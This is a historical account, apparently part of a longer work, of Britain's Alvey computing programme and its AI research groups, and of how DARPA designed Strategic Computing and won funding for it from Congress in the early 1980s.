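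Smaller projects had mixed results. Systems Designers, a software company, worked with Sussex University on two projects to improve POPLOG, a programming system the university had developed before Alvey. The projects cost a little over £280,000, and more than 600 sites around the world held POPLOG licences. POPLOG was useful, but Keliher questioned whether improving a product already on sale counted as pre-competitive research.

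Cambridge University and the company High Level Hardware tried to turn the company's Orion computer into a fast machine for logical inference, a goal similar to that of ICOT's first workstations. The project had a budget of almost £130,000. After nine months both of its assistants left, and the partners abandoned it.

### Why AI had a new name

Officials and researchers used the term IKBS partly to avoid the reputation that AI had acquired since the Lighthill report. Georghiou says that a group of leading AI academics chose it in 1981, when they were ready to rehabilitate their subject. They also wanted to avoid "expert systems", a term people were using loosely. In this account, the new name was meant to get AI considered by funders who might have dismissed it under the old one.

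Michie came to think that the name had done harm. In *Lighthill 17 years on*, Michie (1990) argued that AI was by nature a bridge between computing and the study of the mind, and that Lighthill had discredited this bridge in Britain. By avoiding the words "artificial intelligence", the Alvey officials and their advisers could support some AI work without defending its connection to the study of the mind. Logic programming could pass as computer science, and planning research as operations research, the mathematical study of how to organise complex activities. Machine learning was much harder to justify this way, and Michie said the programme largely left it out.

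He thought this omission caused a practical problem. Programmers built Alvey's expert systems in the usual way, by interviewing specialists and writing down their rules. Psychologists already knew that skilled people often cannot describe what they do. A trained typist, for example, can type the alphabet in seconds but needs several minutes to mark the letters on a blank diagram of the keyboard. Michie preferred programs that worked out the rules from a record of the specialist's decisions. By 1990 companies were selling systems built this way, including one for Siemens with more than 30,000 rules.

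Michie had worked on these methods himself, so he had a personal interest in the argument. He had also lobbied for the IKBS programme in 1981. The programme was broader than his criticism suggests. Georghiou lists vision, speech and natural language among the areas it supported, along with knowledge-based systems and logic programming. But the list does not include machine learning, which supports Michie's specific complaint. It is less clear whether the name caused the gap, since the programme's managers may have left machine learning out because they expected quicker results from expert systems.

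The benefit of the name is also easy to exaggerate. Officials in the Cabinet Office admitted that they could not judge the technical proposals, so they probably would not have reacted strongly to the words "artificial intelligence". The industrialists on the Alvey committee knew what IKBS meant and still reduced its share. The name probably helped most inside the research council and among its scientific advisers, who remembered Lighthill's criticisms. Even the council did not use it strictly, since SERC and the directorate ran a joint special interest group under the name of artificial intelligence.

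### What the evaluations found

Ken Guy and colleagues from the universities of Manchester and Sussex wrote the main official evaluation, *Evaluation of the Alvey programme for advanced information technology* (Guy, 1991). The Department of Trade and Industry, which had absorbed the Department of Industry in 1983, commissioned it with the research council. The evaluators followed the programme while it was running, from 1983 to 1990, so they could see problems as they arose, but they finished too early to judge whether the research would bring long-term benefits.

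Georghiou, who was one of them, says they found the technical aims largely met. That standard was not very demanding, because the committee had set few measurable aims. Ostler, who had worked on the successor programme as a civil servant, was harsher. He granted that Alvey had produced a respectable body of research, but wrote that Britain had less of a VLSI industry than when the programme began, and that software engineers were no closer to methods that industry could adopt.

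The evaluators thought the programme had partly met its structural aims. It had created a large community of researchers and a pattern of co-operation between universities and companies that later programmes copied. Only three of Keliher's interviewees criticised the principle of collaboration, though most of the interviewees had taken part in the programme or helped to run it. Ostler agreed that the programme had brought together people who would not otherwise have met and worked together, but he saw no evidence that companies had adopted new technology faster as a result.

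The commercial results were weak. GEC and Plessey, two of the largest recipients, were losing ground to foreign competitors by the end of the programme. The evaluators found that British companies had gained some new AI skills from the IKBS work, but few were willing or able to turn the research into products. The academics were especially critical of their industrial partners.

Some rules made matters worse. One project was delayed because it had to use a British computer, which someone compared to a Trabant and the American alternative to a Ferrari. Oakley himself regretted the bulk purchase of the Series 63, an untried GEC computer that caused more trouble for AI researchers than for software engineers.

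Georghiou partly blames the government's insistence on pre-competitive research. Ministers distrusted any support for work close to the market, so the programme did little to involve the people who would use the results or to find investors willing to wait for a return. He also thinks the programme did too little to increase the supply of trained people, although, according to Hansard, the government had announced separate money for that in December 1982.

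In hindsight, Georghiou sees some longer-term benefits. He describes a project on mobile information systems at Racal, a maker of military radios, as an important step towards the mobile telephone service that became Vodafone. However, Alvey can have contributed little to the launch of that service, which opened in 1985, because the directorate had announced its first major collaborative project, in software engineering, only in April 1984.

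The separate evaluation of IKBS, by Erik Arnold, a consultant at Booz, Allen and Hamilton, was more favourable. According to a summary in *Contemporary Cybernetics*, he called IKBS a big success in reviving AI in Britain. He estimated that very few scientists, and probably only one university department, could do the work at the start. By 1987 IKBS projects involved 36 universities and polytechnics and more than 40 companies. These figures are not directly comparable, because a department could take part without being strong in AI, and Arnold's low estimate of the starting point makes the recovery look larger. In his own article, Arnold wrote that the programme had strengthened the body of academic researchers but was only beginning to build up AI in industry.

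Arnold was also a visiting fellow at the Sussex research unit that helped carry out the official evaluation, so the two verdicts are not fully independent. They agree on the main point about AI, that universities gained much more than companies did.

### How the programme ended

Nobody had planned what would happen after five years. A SERC working party made the first formal proposal. It began to consider a successor in 1985, before the programme was half over, and in October about 300 academics met to discuss its draft, which asked for an extra £25 million a year for university research.

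The government encouraged industry to form its own committee, and Austin Bide, the head of the drug company Glaxo, agreed to chair it. In November 1986 the Bide committee proposed a five-year programme costing more than £1 billion, with £425 million from the government. The public money would pay for British participation in ESPRIT, further research, and new projects in which computer suppliers and users developed products together. The committee argued that without a programme at home, British companies would be weak partners in European projects.

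Ministers delayed their answer beyond the general election of June 1987. That summer Plessey suspended work on a speech-controlled word processor, one of the large demonstration projects, and GEC pulled out of several chip projects, blaming the uncertainty over what would follow Alvey. In October the Manchester and Sussex evaluators warned that research teams were already breaking up and that much of the benefit could be lost.

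The government eventually chose a much smaller successor, the Information Engineering Advanced Technology Programme. Ostler put its budget at less than £60 million over three years, and companies faced tighter limits on the support they could receive. Some British groups could still get money from ESPRIT, although Hansard records that Baker had told Parliament in May 1983 that ESPRIT and Alvey should complement each other.

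Ostler complained that the government had created a research community under one set of rules and then withdrawn 90 per cent of the money for collaboration within Britain. The cut appears smaller from his other figures. Alvey's budget of £200 million over five years averaged £40 million a year, while its successor had just under £20 million a year, a fall of a little more than half before inflation. Ostler did not explain the difference. Companies were also slow to take up the new money, so spending may have fallen further than the budgets.

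The government had reasons for ending Alvey. Timothy Walker, who ran the successor programme, argued that there was no point in repeating Alvey if it had failed to reduce the barriers to collaboration, and no need to if it had succeeded. Kenneth Clarke, the minister responsible in 1987, said that industry should pay more as research came closer to the market. John Fairclough, the government's chief scientific adviser, pointed out that much of the money had gone to companies that already relied on the state for most of their research funds. Even Oakley said that a programme's success was not in itself a reason to continue it, and was in some ways a reason to stop.

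These arguments are stronger for companies than for universities. If Alvey had taught GEC to value collaborative research, GEC could pay for more of it from its profits. A university department had no such income and would have to find another grant or let its researchers go. At its peak in the financial year 1985–86, Alvey supplied £40 million of the £71.5 million that SERC spent on information technology. Walker's argument also depends on five years being long enough, but the Alvey committee had asked for ten years of work on IKBS. Ostler was responsible for IKBS at the Department of Trade and Industry from 1988 to 1990, and he wrote that the department had completely forgotten the ten-year plan by then.

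## The British research groups that were ready for Alvey money

The Alvey directorate committed most of its money in less than two years. Nobody could build a research group from nothing in that time, so universities that already had people working on AI or a related field had a large advantage. Keliher ranked the leading universities by their number of IKBS projects, using provisional funding figures from September 1987. The last column gives each university's Alvey grants from SERC in all subjects, including chips and software.

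| University | IKBS projects | Alvey funding for IKBS projects (£ million) | All Alvey grants from SERC (£ million) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Imperial College | 18 | 2.17 | 4.7 |
| Edinburgh | 14 | 1.39 | 5.3 |
| Sussex | 10 | 0.63 | 1.6 or less |
| Cambridge | 8 | 0.53 | 3.0 |
| Manchester | 6 | 1.34 | 3.9 |
| Strathclyde | 6 | 0.81 | 2.0 |

Universities used more than the £50 million that the Alvey committee had planned for them. SERC had awarded almost £70 million by 1986.

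### Edinburgh

At the start of 1973 Edinburgh had four AI research groups. One of them, led by Donald Michie, reported nearly 80 papers, books and theses from 1968 to 1973. Edinburgh researchers had designed POP-2, a programming language that supported much of Britain's AI research and teaching. They had also built FREDDY II, a robot that could pick parts out of a heap and assemble them. The robot project ended in February 1973, two months before the research council published the Lighthill report. Michie points out that Edinburgh also lost a chance to grow, because the council's own computing committee had marked machine intelligence for increased support in 1972.

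Edinburgh kept AI but reorganised it. In 1974 an internal review recommended a single Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University* (Howe, 2007). Michie moved into a separate research unit, and Christopher Longuet-Higgins left for Sussex. Bernard Meltzer, who worked on automated reasoning, led the department until 1977, when Jim Howe took over. In 1979 two of its theorists, Rod Burstall and Gordon Plotkin, transferred to Computer Science. By then the department had only four academic staff, according to Williams (2024).

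Before 1974 Edinburgh had taught AI only to postgraduates. The new department agreed to teach undergraduates too, partly to strengthen its ties with the rest of the faculty. It introduced a course on computational modelling in 1974–75, an introductory course in 1978–79 and a joint degree with linguistics by 1982. Teaching probably helped the department survive, because a university has reason to keep lecturers who have students even if a research council has lost interest in their subject. Howe does not say, however, that teaching saved the department.

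Research continued on a smaller scale. David Warren, as a doctoral student, turned Prolog into a practical programming language. Alan Bundy wrote programs that solved mathematical problems by reasoning about which method to try. Howe developed teaching programs for schoolchildren, including children with disabilities. In 1981 a small company began making the department's "turtle", a motorised cart that children could steer by writing a program, and schools bought more than 1,000 of them.

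*Edinburgh AI Dept* (Bundy, 1983) describes Edinburgh's AI department in September 1983, three months after the Alvey directorate opened. The department had supplied AI programming languages to more than 200 laboratories around the world. SERC was paying for its research on robots and for a team that provided programming languages to AI researchers throughout Britain. Systems Designers, the software company that later worked with Sussex on POPLOG, was funding a teaching post.

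The robotics group was also working with GEC on mechanical design and seeking money for a small "Design and Make" demonstration. In November 1983 the government announced a study of a much larger system called Design to Product, which GEC had proposed with the department as a partner. According to Hansard (1984), the system would turn design concepts into finished products with little human help. It became Alvey's most expensive large demonstration project, with a budget of £8.9 million. The similar names and aims suggest that the project grew out of the existing collaboration. If so, Edinburgh had a plan and an industrial partner before the money came.

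Howe says that the department's academic staff rose from 4 to 15 through the funding schemes that accompanied Alvey. From 1983 it offered a master's degree in knowledge-based systems, which produced 40 to 50 graduates a year, and many of them went on to join its 60 or so doctoral students. In 1984 it helped found a speech research centre with five years of Alvey funding. Edinburgh was also a partner in Plessey's speech-controlled word processor, so it was vulnerable when the company suspended work on that project in 1987. In 1989 Edinburgh and several other universities won funding from outside Alvey, for a research centre on human communication supported by the Economic and Social Research Council.

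British companies were asking the department for more technical help than it could give. Howe therefore set up the Artificial Intelligence Applications Institute, a non-profit organisation that would earn its own income from projects and training for companies. This allowed the department to respond to industry without turning its few lecturers into consultants. Howe dates the institute's launch to July 1983, but Bundy wrote in September that it was still at an advanced stage of planning, so the university had probably approved it before it began work. It covered its costs from the beginning, and after ten years it had about twenty technical staff and a turnover of just under £1 million a year.

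### Imperial College

Robert Kowalski, who led logic programming at Imperial College, had intended to leave computing. In Archives of IT's *Bob Kowalski* (2020), he recalls that he looked for other jobs after finishing his doctorate at Edinburgh in 1970 and narrowly missed getting one in mathematics at Essex. Meltzer kept him on with a research grant and let him spend about half his time on his own questions. In those years he developed much of the theory of logic programming, while his collaborators in Marseille created Prolog.

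Kowalski moved to Imperial in 1975 as Reader in Theory of Computing. Some people there objected, reasonably in his view, that he knew too little about computers, and he had to teach subjects he had never studied. That year he won a three-year grant from the research council for "Predicate Logic as a Programming Language". *Curriculum Vitae* (Kowalski, 2015) lists another council grant, for "Logic Programming", which he held with Keith Clark from 1978 to 1981. The council therefore supported his group throughout the years when British AI was out of favour. Neither grant title mentions AI. The computing label probably helped, but the titles alone cannot prove that the council would have refused the same work under the name of AI.

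The group also raised money from less obvious sources. In 1978 Kowalski began teaching logic to twelve-year-olds at his daughter's school, and his group developed a version of Prolog for small computers that schools could use. The research council, the Nuffield Foundation and the home computer maker Sinclair Research funded this work. It was very different from building an industrial expert system, but the group employed research assistants on it and produced usable software.

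When Japan chose logic programming for its Fifth Generation project, Kowalski was Britain's most senior academic in the field. Japanese institutions asked to send visitors to his group, and he accepted three without guidance from the British government. He had to "fight quite hard" to get logic programming into Alvey. He was still a reader until 1982, he was not British, and the professors whom officials consulted preferred other approaches to computing. *Logic Programming in the Fifth Generation* (Kowalski, 1982) argued that the Japanese had recognised the value of logic programming for databases and software specification as well as for AI.

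Lord (Brian) Flowers, who had asked Lighthill for his report, supported part of this complaint in January 1984. According to Hansard, he told the House of Lords that Britain was ahead of Japan in declarative languages, which include Prolog, but that Alvey supported them only within its IKBS work. Flowers then headed Imperial College, so he had an interest in the matter.

Kowalski was nevertheless close to the decision-makers. From 1980 to 1983 he sat on the SERC subcommittee that, according to Sparck Jones, first proposed a long-term IKBS programme in May 1982. That year he organised a SERC workshop on logic programming and spent nearly three weeks studying the Fifth Generation project in Japan. He helped write Alvey's IKBS strategy, and in 1984 he co-ordinated its research on inference. His memory of logic programming as ignored fits the programme's beginning better than its later years.

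His grants show how quickly the group grew. Only one of his 1981 grants has a stated number of staff, and it paid for two research assistants. In 1986 four Alvey grants, which he shared with colleagues, paid for eight, three of whom worked on the adviser for social security benefits. Other groups at Imperial also received IKBS money, some of it for Flagship, the expensive computer design project.

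The benefits project shows why companies and government departments needed Imperial. Bench-Capon, who worked on it for the Department of Health and Social Security, recalls a team of civil servants, programmers, sociologists and consultants who knew little about AI except that people wrote it in Lisp. They asked Imperial to join, and it sent Kowalski and his former student Marek Sergot, whose work was directly relevant to benefit rules. The pair were developing ways to express law as a logic program, and their group translated the British Nationality Act into one.

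Kowalski partly blames Alvey for years of turmoil in the college's computing department, where groups with rival technologies competed for support at one another's expense. He says the same happened across Britain. His own group found other sponsors. Hitachi supported it from 1985 to 1994, ESPRIT paid for several projects from 1989, and Fujitsu began a five-year grant in 1990.

### Sussex, Essex and the Turing Institute

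Sussex had Longuet-Higgins, the POPLOG programming system and a company willing to develop it further. This was enough for Sussex to join more IKBS projects than any university except Imperial and Edinburgh. But its projects brought in an average of only £63,000 each, compared with about £120,000 at Imperial. Sussex was also a partner in Racal's large demonstration project on mobile information systems.

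The University of Essex also had an AI group in the 1970s, but Essex was not among the universities with the most IKBS projects or the ten with the largest Alvey grants. Keliher's rankings leave out smaller recipients, so Essex's absence does not mean that its group had disappeared.

Michie co-founded the Turing Institute in Glasgow in 1983 and brought his work on machine learning there. He said that Alvey had largely left out the subject and that private initiatives had to keep the research going in Britain.

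The institute did take part in Alvey's training scheme. The programme paid for "journeymen", most of them company employees, to spend six months there or at Imperial learning to build knowledge-based systems while working on a problem that mattered to their employer. Keliher places the institute at Strathclyde University, which had six IKBS projects, but does not say how many of them were the institute's.

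### The people who had left

Michie wrote that most of the trained AI scientists who lost their jobs after the Lighthill report found work overseas. He thought the most gifted were the most likely to go, because foreign laboratories wanted them most. He gave no numbers and was describing the destruction of his own laboratory, but he was well placed to know where its researchers went.

Most of the senior people whose moves Howe and Kowalski describe stayed in Britain. Longuet-Higgins went to Sussex and Kowalski to London, while Burstall and Plotkin changed departments. Michie wrote mainly about "our young people" leaving. If he was right, Britain lost the researchers who would have been ready to lead projects and supervise students ten years later. This would also explain why Edinburgh had a worldwide reputation but only four academic staff.

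In his 1984 speech, Flowers said that many of the best graduates in software and electronics had gone abroad, especially to the United States, because British industry offered them few jobs and universities were shrinking. Britain now had a shortage, and he thought it needed to educate and employ at least twice as many graduates over the next five years if Alvey was to succeed within a decade.

Some of the emigrants returned. An Alvey official told Keliher that several very good researchers in computer vision had come back from the United States, which gave that part of the programme a strong start. Stansell's *Alvey Provides Model for Collaboration* also reports that the programme was praised for attracting leading scientists back to Britain. Neither source gives a number, so it is unclear how much of the earlier loss these returns made up.

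### How much expertise Britain had

Arnold thought Britain had very few AI scientists before Alvey and probably only one capable department. The summary of his evaluation in *Contemporary Cybernetics* does not name the department, but it was almost certainly Edinburgh. Bundy called it the only department of AI in any university. Its research covered robotics, vision, language, planning, mathematical reasoning and expert systems, and no other British group had a comparable range.

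Britain had several strong AI groups in narrow subjects, most of them dependent on a few people, so the finding is too pessimistic if it means that only one university could run a good AI project. Imperial was a world leader in logic programming, Sussex had software that other researchers wanted, and Cambridge had Sparck Jones, who helped write the IKBS strategy.

The number of AI scientists is harder to check because it depends on who counts as one. Edinburgh's four academic staff do not include everyone who worked there on research grants. A count of AI departments could easily have missed Kowalski, whose post was in the theory of computing. By the summer of 1985 researchers had submitted 158 applications for IKBS research grants, and the directorate had approved 72 and rejected 80. Many more people therefore wanted to do AI research than Arnold's description suggests, but the high rejection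 rate is consistent with his view that few were ready to do it well.

Industry was in a weaker position. In November 1984 Brian Oakley, the programme's director, said companies were doing too little AI research for a good programme. Of the 103 IKBS projects Keliher counted, 49 involved only universities and 7 involved only companies. Edinburgh and Imperial had representatives on the programme's IKBS advisory committee in 1985, while GEC and ICL, the companies with the most IKBS projects, had none. Their seats gave the two universities an early view of the programme's priorities, though Keliher does not show that their representatives influenced decisions on their own grants.

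### Training more people

The government announced its main training measures in December 1982, four months before it approved Alvey. According to Hansard (1983), it would pay for 70 new university posts in information technology in 1983–84, along with 45 research fellowships and 1,000 extra postgraduate studentships. Most of the studentships were for conversion courses, which taught computing to graduates in other subjects. The government said these measures went well beyond what the Alvey committee had recommended, and it planned further increases over the next two years. But the measures covered all of information technology, and ministers reserved no set number of places for AI.

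Universities had filled most of the first new posts by January 1984. Edinburgh's growth suggests a department with an established reputation could recruit quickly once it had the money. But until new graduates became available, every lecturer it hired was one fewer for other universities and companies.

A student who began a one-year conversion course in October 1983 would finish in autumn 1984, but one who began a three-year doctorate then could not finish before autumn 1986. The directorate had committed 90 per cent of the government's money by about March 1985. The conversion courses could therefore supply junior staff in time for many of the projects, but the first new doctoral graduates would arrive when the programme had little money left to commit. These finishing dates are based on the normal length of the courses, and neither Hansard nor Keliher records where the students went afterwards.

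Companies also needed people who understood AI. By May 1987 the journeyman scheme had trained 36 people from 29 organisations. Other companies learned through clubs. *Transferring expert system technology to potential users* (Ray, 2014) examined Alvey clubs in nine business sectors, where potential users of expert systems could gain experience of them. A club could reach more companies than a six-month placement, but experience of using expert systems is not enough to enable someone to do research on them.

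The shortage continued during the programme, and Georghiou says that difficulties in recruiting and keeping staff held back the research. Small projects were vulnerable to staff leaving, and the loss of two assistants had ended the Orion project at Cambridge. Payments were also irregular. In mid-1985 SERC held back Alvey grants because it expected to overspend, which delayed joint projects with industry. By the end of the year, however, it had a large underspend. One of Keliher's interviewees said the budget was hard to control because SERC had to wait for universities to send in their bills.

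## How Strategic Computing was designed and sold in the United States

Public money for computing research in the United States began to return two years before Japan announced the Fifth Generation project. Robert Kahn took over IPTO, DARPA's computing office, in August 1979 on condition that its budget would grow, and by 1982 the budget had reached $82 million. Kahn and DARPA's next director, Robert Cooper, then argued for much more. The result was Strategic Computing, on which DARPA spent about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993, on top of its existing computing budget.

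*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) gives the fullest account of how the programme won its funding. DARPA commissioned the history and later withdrew its support. Roland and Shiman interviewed many of the people involved but never got full access to the agency's files.

### A recovery that began before Japan

Kahn had joined DARPA in 1972 and become known for his work on computer networks. He and Vinton Cerf designed the rules by which separate networks exchange data, which became the basis of the Internet. This work had obvious military uses, so it did well even under George Heilmeier, who demanded practical results. But Kahn wanted to reverse the cuts that basic research had suffered in those years. Robert Fossum, who succeeded Heilmeier as director in 1977, was less pessimistic about AI and readily accepted Kahn's condition. After inflation, DARPA's budget was still smaller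 in 1979 than in 1970.

Kahn soon wanted more than a return to earlier budgets. He believed that the lean 1970s had left the computing laboratories with more good people and ideas than they could afford to use, so extra money would quickly produce results. He had worked closely with these laboratories for about fifteen years, and Allen Newell, a founder of AI at Carnegie Mellon, described him as the researchers' agent in Washington.

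Kahn also thought three fields were ready for rapid progress. Engineers were learning to put up to 100,000 transistors on a chip. Parallel computers promised much greater speed. AI researchers had some working programs and expected to do much better with faster machines. Nilsson (2013) agrees in *DARPA's Strategic Computing Program* that expert systems and programs for speech and images showed great promise in the early 1980s. *ARPA and SCI*, Gwern's review of Roland and Shiman's history, concludes in hindsight that many of the programme's goals were premature.

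A rough calculation supports the more sceptical view. Roland and Shiman cite an estimate that the human brain performs 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations per second, about 50 billion times as many as a computer of the late 1970s. The fastest machine in Kahn's plans, a specialised signal processor due in 1990, would have performed 10¹² per second, a millionth of the brain's rate. Such estimates are very uncertain, and many useful programs need far less power, but they make it doubtful that the next generation of machines was all that AI in general needed.

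Kahn also missed the importance of personal computers. The Apple II had gone on sale in 1977 and IBM's PC followed in 1981, but most computing professionals, including those around DARPA, looked down on such machines. Companies competing in this new market eventually spent far more on research and development than Strategic Computing did.

### Cooper looks for a way to pay for it

Cooper, an electrical engineer who had run NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, became director of DARPA in July 1981 and intended to stay for exactly four years. His friend Richard DeLauer, the Pentagon's head of research, had recruited him to help with President Reagan's military build-up, which was meant to double defence spending in five years. Cooper thought too much of DARPA's computing research stayed in universities. NASA spent at least 80 per cent of its budget in industry, while DARPA spent about half.

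In *An Interview with Robert S. Cooper* (Norberg, 1993), Cooper recalled that he first asked for more money for basic research, but Congress refused large increases two years in a row. He concluded that he needed a big, highly visible programme with military objectives, paid for from the applied research budget, so that he could spend part of the money on basic research without anyone noticing. If he got $100 million, for example, he hoped to use $30 million or $40 million this way. He told university researchers about the idea. They disliked having specific objectives but accepted them for the sake of the money.

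Cooper was speaking ten years later and may have made his strategy sound more deliberate than it was. He was also sincerely interested in applications, and in the same interview he complained that managers of military projects avoided new technology because a failure could end their careers. He probably wanted the applications both for their own sake and as a way to pay for research.

Cooper and Kahn toured the country to test the idea. University researchers were enthusiastic, but most computer companies were not. Cooper told Roland and Shiman that the companies "had no vision". He told Norberg that IBM, the supercomputer maker Cray and others did not want DARPA influencing the design of future computers.

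Industry's own projects support the second explanation. In early 1982 William Norris, chairman of the computer maker Control Data, invited eighteen industry leaders to a meeting in Florida to discuss joint research. He was responding partly to Michael Dertouzos, head of MIT's computer science laboratory, who had written to company presidents about the danger from Japan. The meeting led to the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), the Texas consortium that later grew larger than ICOT.

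MCC worked on computer-aided design, new types of computer, software and chip packaging. Joining cost a company $150,000 at first and later $1 million, and each member chose which research programmes to support. The companies that paid for a programme had exclusive use of its patents for three years. Nineteen companies had joined by the time MCC opened in September 1983, and it spent about $300 million over the next eight years. Many of the companies were willing to pay for shared research but wanted to control it themselves, and they were wary of government money because of the paperwork and interference that came with it.

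### Three plans in thirteen months

Kahn wrote the first plan for Cooper in September 1982. DARPA produced two more major versions within thirteen months. The technical core changed less than the argument for funding it.

| | September 1982 | May 1983 | October 1983 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated cost | $648–730 million over six years | $689 million for a first phase | About $600 million for the first five years |
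| AI topics | 16 | 12 | 4 to begin with |
| Main reason given | Competition from Japan | The Soviet Union | Defence against larger forces, and economic strength |
| Military applications | Several possibilities, mostly for later | Pilot's assistant, battle management, underwater vehicle | Pilot's associate, battle management, land vehicle |

Kahn first planned to fund chips, supercomputers and AI, each on its own merits. He called the AI topics "generic applications", meaning general abilities, such as understanding speech or drawing up plans, that programmers could later adapt to particular jobs. He expected only one or two specific military uses to make much progress within the six years. He argued mainly that Japan planned to spend five times as much as the United States on general AI technology. Given Japan's success in memory chips, he called AI "the last bastion of U.S. leadership in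 the computer field".

Cooper privately showed the idea to members of Congress and their staff. They liked it, but told him a request for $600 million or $700 million needed a clearer purpose. Kahn's second plan therefore set more specific targets. A speech program, for example, was to understand 10,000 words in an office, or 500 in a noisy cockpit. The programme would now last ten years, and its second phase would concentrate on military systems. Universities would receive 25 to 30 per cent of the money, and most of the rest would go to industry.

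The final plan, DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), appeared on 28 October. It began with four areas of AI: vision, speech, natural language and expert systems. DARPA would add others as basic research matured. The programme would cost $50 million in its first year, $95 million in its second and $150 million in its third.

Cooper's influence was clearest in the military applications, which now had demanding specifications. The autonomous land vehicle, for example, was to drive itself 50 kilometres across country at up to 60 kilometres an hour, inspect a target and report back. Roland and Shiman give DARPA's estimates of what this required. The vehicle needed an expert system with about 6,500 rules that could apply 7,000 rules per second, whereas existing systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 per second. Its vision system had to carry out at least 10 billion instructions per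 second, some 250 times as many as conventional computers could manage. All this equipment had to fit into 15 cubic feet and use less than a kilowatt of power.

Military applications were much more prominent in the argument for the programme than in its early budget, which was closer to Kahn's priorities. In its first three years, the programme was to spend $48 million of its $295 million on applications, or 16 per cent. In the May plan, the share for the whole first phase had been 19 per cent. DARPA expected spending on applications to rise quickly in the late 1980s, but most of the early money was for chips, computers, AI and shared equipment.

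DARPA's October plan also reported a shortage of people in AI and in the design of computers built from very dense chips. DARPA wanted about ten groups to develop the technology and another five to ten to apply it, each with at least 100 professionals, or 1,500 to 2,000 people in total. It planned to hire most of them through contracts with industry, because it feared a "dangerous depletion" of university computer science that would slow both research and teaching. Kahn may well have been right that the laboratories had good projects they could not afford, but they could not have staffed a programme of this size by themselves.

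### The quarrel over applications

Kahn and Cooper agreed that better computers would help the armed forces, but not on whether DARPA could say in advance what the research would produce and when. Kahn wanted to build a "technology base" of chips, machines and programs, and expected uses to follow from it. He liked to say that research was like Lewis and Clark's expedition to the American West in the early 1800s, which was needed because the explorers did not know what they would find.

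Cooper wanted named products, dates and tests of progress so that Congress would know what it was buying and DARPA could tell a slow project from a failed one. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* suggests that Cooper also understood how uncertain the research was, but thought DARPA had to make definite promises to get a larger budget. A team that had to meet a narrow target to keep those promises might neglect a more promising line of research.

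DARPA's diagrams reflected the disagreement. Kahn drew the programme as a pyramid with chips at the bottom, then computers, then AI, then military applications. Advances at each level would make new things possible at the level above. The same document also had a timeline leading to demonstrations, which resembled a NASA schedule. In the October plan, DARPA kept the pyramid but reversed the direction of influence. The applications would determine what the AI programs had to do, the programs would determine the computers, and the computers would determine the chips.

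Engineers building the land vehicle could design it around existing computers, but that would put little pressure on other researchers to invent better ones. If they waited for the new computers, they might miss their own deadlines. Roland and Shiman point out that DARPA had no clear procedure for matching work on the vehicle with work on the computers.

The ambiguity helped get the plan accepted. Researchers could see support for their fields in the pyramid, and members of Congress could see products in the timeline. DARPA also warned that the timelines could change as new opportunities appeared, which gave Kahn some of the freedom he wanted.

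Lynn Conway wrote much of this final version. She had come to DARPA from the Xerox research centre in Palo Alto in August 1983 to help Kahn run the programme. With Carver Mead of the California Institute of Technology, she had simplified the rules for designing chips and written the standard textbook on the subject. She had taught a course at MIT in which students designed chips, sent the designs to a factory over a computer network and received working chips within weeks. DARPA later paid for a similar service for researchers, the kind of shared equipment Kahn wanted more of. Conway's particular strength, however, was organising people.

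While Kahn was in hospital in the late summer of 1983, Cooper asked Conway to turn the May plan into something he could sell to Congress. She took a small team to a contractor's office, away from DARPA, where they shortened the list of topics and strengthened the military case. Kahn found the result "punchy" and "inflammatory". He agreed to supply the timelines Cooper still wanted, using estimates from experts around the country, but only if the document listed no author. Conway had some copies bound in hardcover, which was unusual for a DARPA working paper.

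The quarrel continued after the programme started. Conway believed she was running a programme for the whole agency, while Kahn thought he was running it from IPTO. Cooper, who spoke of "creative tension" between them, did not make clear who was in charge. In July 1984 he moved the programme into his own office. By November he had created a separate office for several of the military applications and moved Conway there. This reduced the friction but put an administrative barrier between the people building applications and those working on the technology they were supposed to use. Conway left for the University of Michigan in March 1985.

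### One plan for three audiences

Researchers were the easiest audience to win over because the money was new and DARPA did not have to end existing projects to pay for the programme. Cooper, Kahn and Conway went to meetings of DARPA-funded researchers, where they emphasised better equipment and long-term support and put the military uses last. Commentators in the computer press thought the goals extremely ambitious but did not seem to worry that failure might damage the whole field.

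Many researchers were more concerned that MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford would get most of the money. DARPA replied that there would be too much work for the established laboratories alone, and that Cooper would insist on open competition. However, the written plan promised competition only for most hardware and software. For the most advanced AI work, DARPA intended to consult leading figures in the field and choose the recipients directly, which favoured people who were already well known.

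Cooper emphasised to the Pentagon what the machines would do in battle. According to *Computer technology* in Issues in Science and Technology, DARPA had an application for each main service: the pilot's associate for the Air Force, battle management for the Navy and robotic vehicles for the Army. DARPA's written plan illustrated the need with a story about a radar that tracked aircraft automatically. In a recent conflict, enemy pilots approached in groups of four and then suddenly split up. The radar tried to follow the centre of the group and lost all four aircraft. Programmers needed several days to correct the fault and send new software to the front. DARPA argued that an intelligent system could adapt on the spot.

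Japanese competition was the most effective argument for the programme in Congress. Edward Feigenbaum, whose book with Pamela McCorduck had spread alarm about Japan, told a House committee that reasoning machines were inevitable and recommended DARPA as part of the American response. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a leading staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, complained to Cooper that DARPA seemed indifferent to the Japanese threat. He thought Congress should give the programme substantially more than the $50 million Cooper wanted for its first year.

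Cooper and Kahn were less worried than Battista. They had visited Japan, including ICOT, and come home convinced that the Japanese were far behind in computing and had chosen the wrong technical approach. Cooper later admitted that he had used the Japanese threat "unabashedly" in private conversations with politicians, and said he had gone to Japan to collect material for the argument. Both men presented the danger as more urgent than they believed it was, though Kahn did think that the United States had to protect its lead.

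Congress approved the programme in the defence appropriations act, which Reagan signed on 8 December 1983. Only a year or two earlier, Congress had refused Cooper's requests for more basic research. The military applications and the fear of Japan made a large increase in funding acceptable, although Cooper still intended to spend part of the money on basic research.

### What the critics said

The most public opposition came from Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group that began as an electronic discussion at the Xerox research centre in 1981. Its members feared nuclear war and saw the programme as a plan to build "killer robots". DARPA presented the land vehicle as a scout, but the group's members expected the Army to turn it into a robot tank, and asked how its computer would recognise friendly soldiers or children in its path. Two prominent members, Severo Ornstein and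 the AI researcher Terry Winograd, argued that computers were too unreliable to control weapons, especially nuclear weapons.

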